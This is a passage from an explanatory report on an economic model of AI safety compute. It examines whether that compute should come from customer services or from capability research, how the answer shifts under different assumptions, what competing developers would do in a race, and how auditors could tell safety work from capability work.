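| Research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 1.7 points | 2.1% | 0.8 points |
| Research, if customers can't use any of them | 1.7 points | 1.2% | 1.5 points |

Customers are the better source if they can use the freed chips; otherwise research is. The two are equal when customers would receive 63.5 per cent of all compute after the takeoff, a share Gan calls the funding threshold.

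### How firm the threshold is

The answer can change if the developer puts more than 64 per cent of its compute into capability research instead of 50. At 65 per cent, removing one percentage point causes a delay of 0.09 months instead of 0.11, because each point is a smaller part of the research effort. This small change raises the funding threshold to 97.4 per cent, more than customers could ever receive, so the compute should come from research in every case.

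Developers differ in which source of compute for safety is better. Estimates cited by Gan put research and development at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that research is the better source, though they may overstate research's share. A rule specifying where developers should find the compute might therefore need revising every year.

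The answer also depends on how quickly extra services lose their value to customers. If value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, the threshold is 240 per cent, and the compute should always come from research. If value rises with the three-quarters power of compute, the threshold is 43 per cent, and the compute should come from customer services even if customers can't use the freed chips. Short-run estimates of demand for AI suggest that the value of extra services falls quickly, which would favour taking the compute from research.

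The risk figures are weaker still, because Gan assumes them instead of estimating them. The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose authors said they were highly uncertain. The same example supposes that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40 per cent, and Gan uses that guess to set how productive safety research is. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the early-spending plan reduces it to 14 per cent, but the funding threshold stays at 63.5 per cent, so the comparison between customers and research doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

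### Who would pay in money

Gan measures customers' losses in services and leaves out prices, so the model can't show who would bear the monetary cost. The example of four competing firms gives some idea. If the share of compute for customers falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent, each firm sells about 22 per cent less, or 12.5 units instead of 16, but still pays 20 for each of the original 16.

| Who moves compute from customers to safety | Price | Profit of a firm that does | Profit of a firm that doesn't |
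|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.0 | – | 256 |
| One firm | 36.9 | 141 | 285 |
| All four | 50.0 | 305 | – |

A firm that reserves computing power for safety on its own loses 45 per cent of its profit. If all four firms must do so, their profits rise by 19 per cent because the reduced supply pushes up the price. Customers then pay for all the extra safety work and for the firms' extra profit. A government could tax some of that extra profit, though there would be less of it if customers could switch to open models from abroad.

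An agreement among companies to sell less would look much like a cartel. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) suggests that the law should distinguish agreements about the pace of research from agreements about prices or output. If companies instead took the computing power for safety from capability research, they could sell as much as before, so prices would not immediately rise. Customers would mainly wait longer for better models, as they would under a shared pause.

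The 70 per cent minimum for customers, by contrast, would probably lower prices. A developer that now gives customers 45 per cent of its compute would have over 50 per cent more to sell. If customers are waiting for capacity, it could sell them the extra at the current price. To sell the rest it would have to charge less, and its revenue would fall unless demand responded strongly. So the proposal could benefit today's customers at investors' expense.

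### When developers race each other

Gan's comparison of customers and research covers one regulated developer and leaves out the competitors a real one has to think about. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* extends the same model to three developers, each of which chooses how much compute to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all of them have.

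A developer should accept a month's delay if the reduction in danger outweighs what it loses. If one rule binds all three, nobody loses ground to a rival, and a month is worth waiting for if it reduces the danger by just 0.25 per cent. A racing developer needs a reduction of 8.3 per cent:

0.25 + 0.5 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3

The 0.25 reflects impatience, since later profits are worth less. The 0.5 arises because each developer counts only the third of the danger it creates that falls on itself. The 7.5 is the value of a better chance of winning the prize.

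| Three developers | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| All race, with 25% reserved for safety | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for it, 35% for rivals | 20 months for rivals | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

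In Gan's model, reserving a quarter of compute for safety reduces the risk, but the developers respond by putting all the remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers. That is unrealistic, because the model leaves customer revenue, which real companies need, out of the developers' goals. Still, it shows why the AI Futures Project combines its safety minimum with a minimum for customers. Without the customer minimum, a company could take the safety compute from its customers and avoid slowing its capability research.

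In the model, a company that slows down alone achieves about 27 per cent of what a common rule would, and its rivals slow down somewhat too. This partly contradicts the argument that a careful company which stops only hands the lead to others. But if the prize is small compared with what every survivor keeps, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

Gan assumed the 50 per cent research share, and then chose how strongly speed affects the prize so that racing developers would pick that share. The calculation therefore does not prove that competition explains how fast developers move today. If the initial risk is 25 per cent instead of 75 per cent, a common rule still lowers it, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

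Competition also favours speed in other race models. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) study firms that choose once how to divide their resources between speed and safety. According to Gan, they find that firms shift towards speed when the same total resources are split among more of them. In Gan's own model, developers put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research when there are two of them, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the most the model allows, when there are four or five.

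In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose risk depends on how far their technology has moved ahead of what is safe. The firms can agree to pause without a government when they are level and not too far beyond the safe limit. But both firms racing at full speed can also remain an equilibrium, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. A subsidy for safety research would therefore make the race less dangerous but might not stop it.

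### Telling safety research from capability research

A tax on all compute has a practical advantage over a safety minimum because nobody has to decide what counts as safety. An auditor can often tell whether chips are serving customers or training a model, but it is much harder to tell whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Many experiments do both, and the developer knows far more about its own research than the auditor does.

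Under the proposed split of 70, 25 and 5 per cent, small amounts of mislabelling would matter a great deal. If a company secretly used a fifth of its safety compute for capability research, its capability share would double from 5 to 10 per cent. By Gan's formula, it would finish the takeoff in about 28 months, while honest rivals would take 33, and that five-month lead might be worth far more than any fine.

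The AI Futures Project would deal with this by requiring companies to publish the code and results of the research they run on their safety compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would only need to check that the company had published the work. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety non-profits.

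If safety research has to be published, companies won't want to use their best models and production code in experiments that rivals will read about, so they may study older or simpler systems instead. The AI Futures Project would exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exemptions. These exemptions bring back some of the judgement that publication was meant to avoid. The project therefore proposes starting with a minimum of 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability.

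Genuine safety research can also speed up capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that the 25 per cent reserved for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of capability research, doubling the effective amount of capability research. Gan finds that uncertainty about this side effect adds more risk than uncertainty about how well safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, a regulator that sets fixed shares in advance comes within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest risk it could have reached with full knowledge. If it does, the gap can be 5.9 points, because safety work then delays progress less and the regulator could have required more of it.

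Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside the companies, much as bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. The evaluators could examine the experiments without making them public. They would need better records than companies keep now, since even Anthropic's estimate of its safety share relied on rough labels. The companies would probably pay for more detailed records, and researchers would spend some time explaining what each experiment was for.
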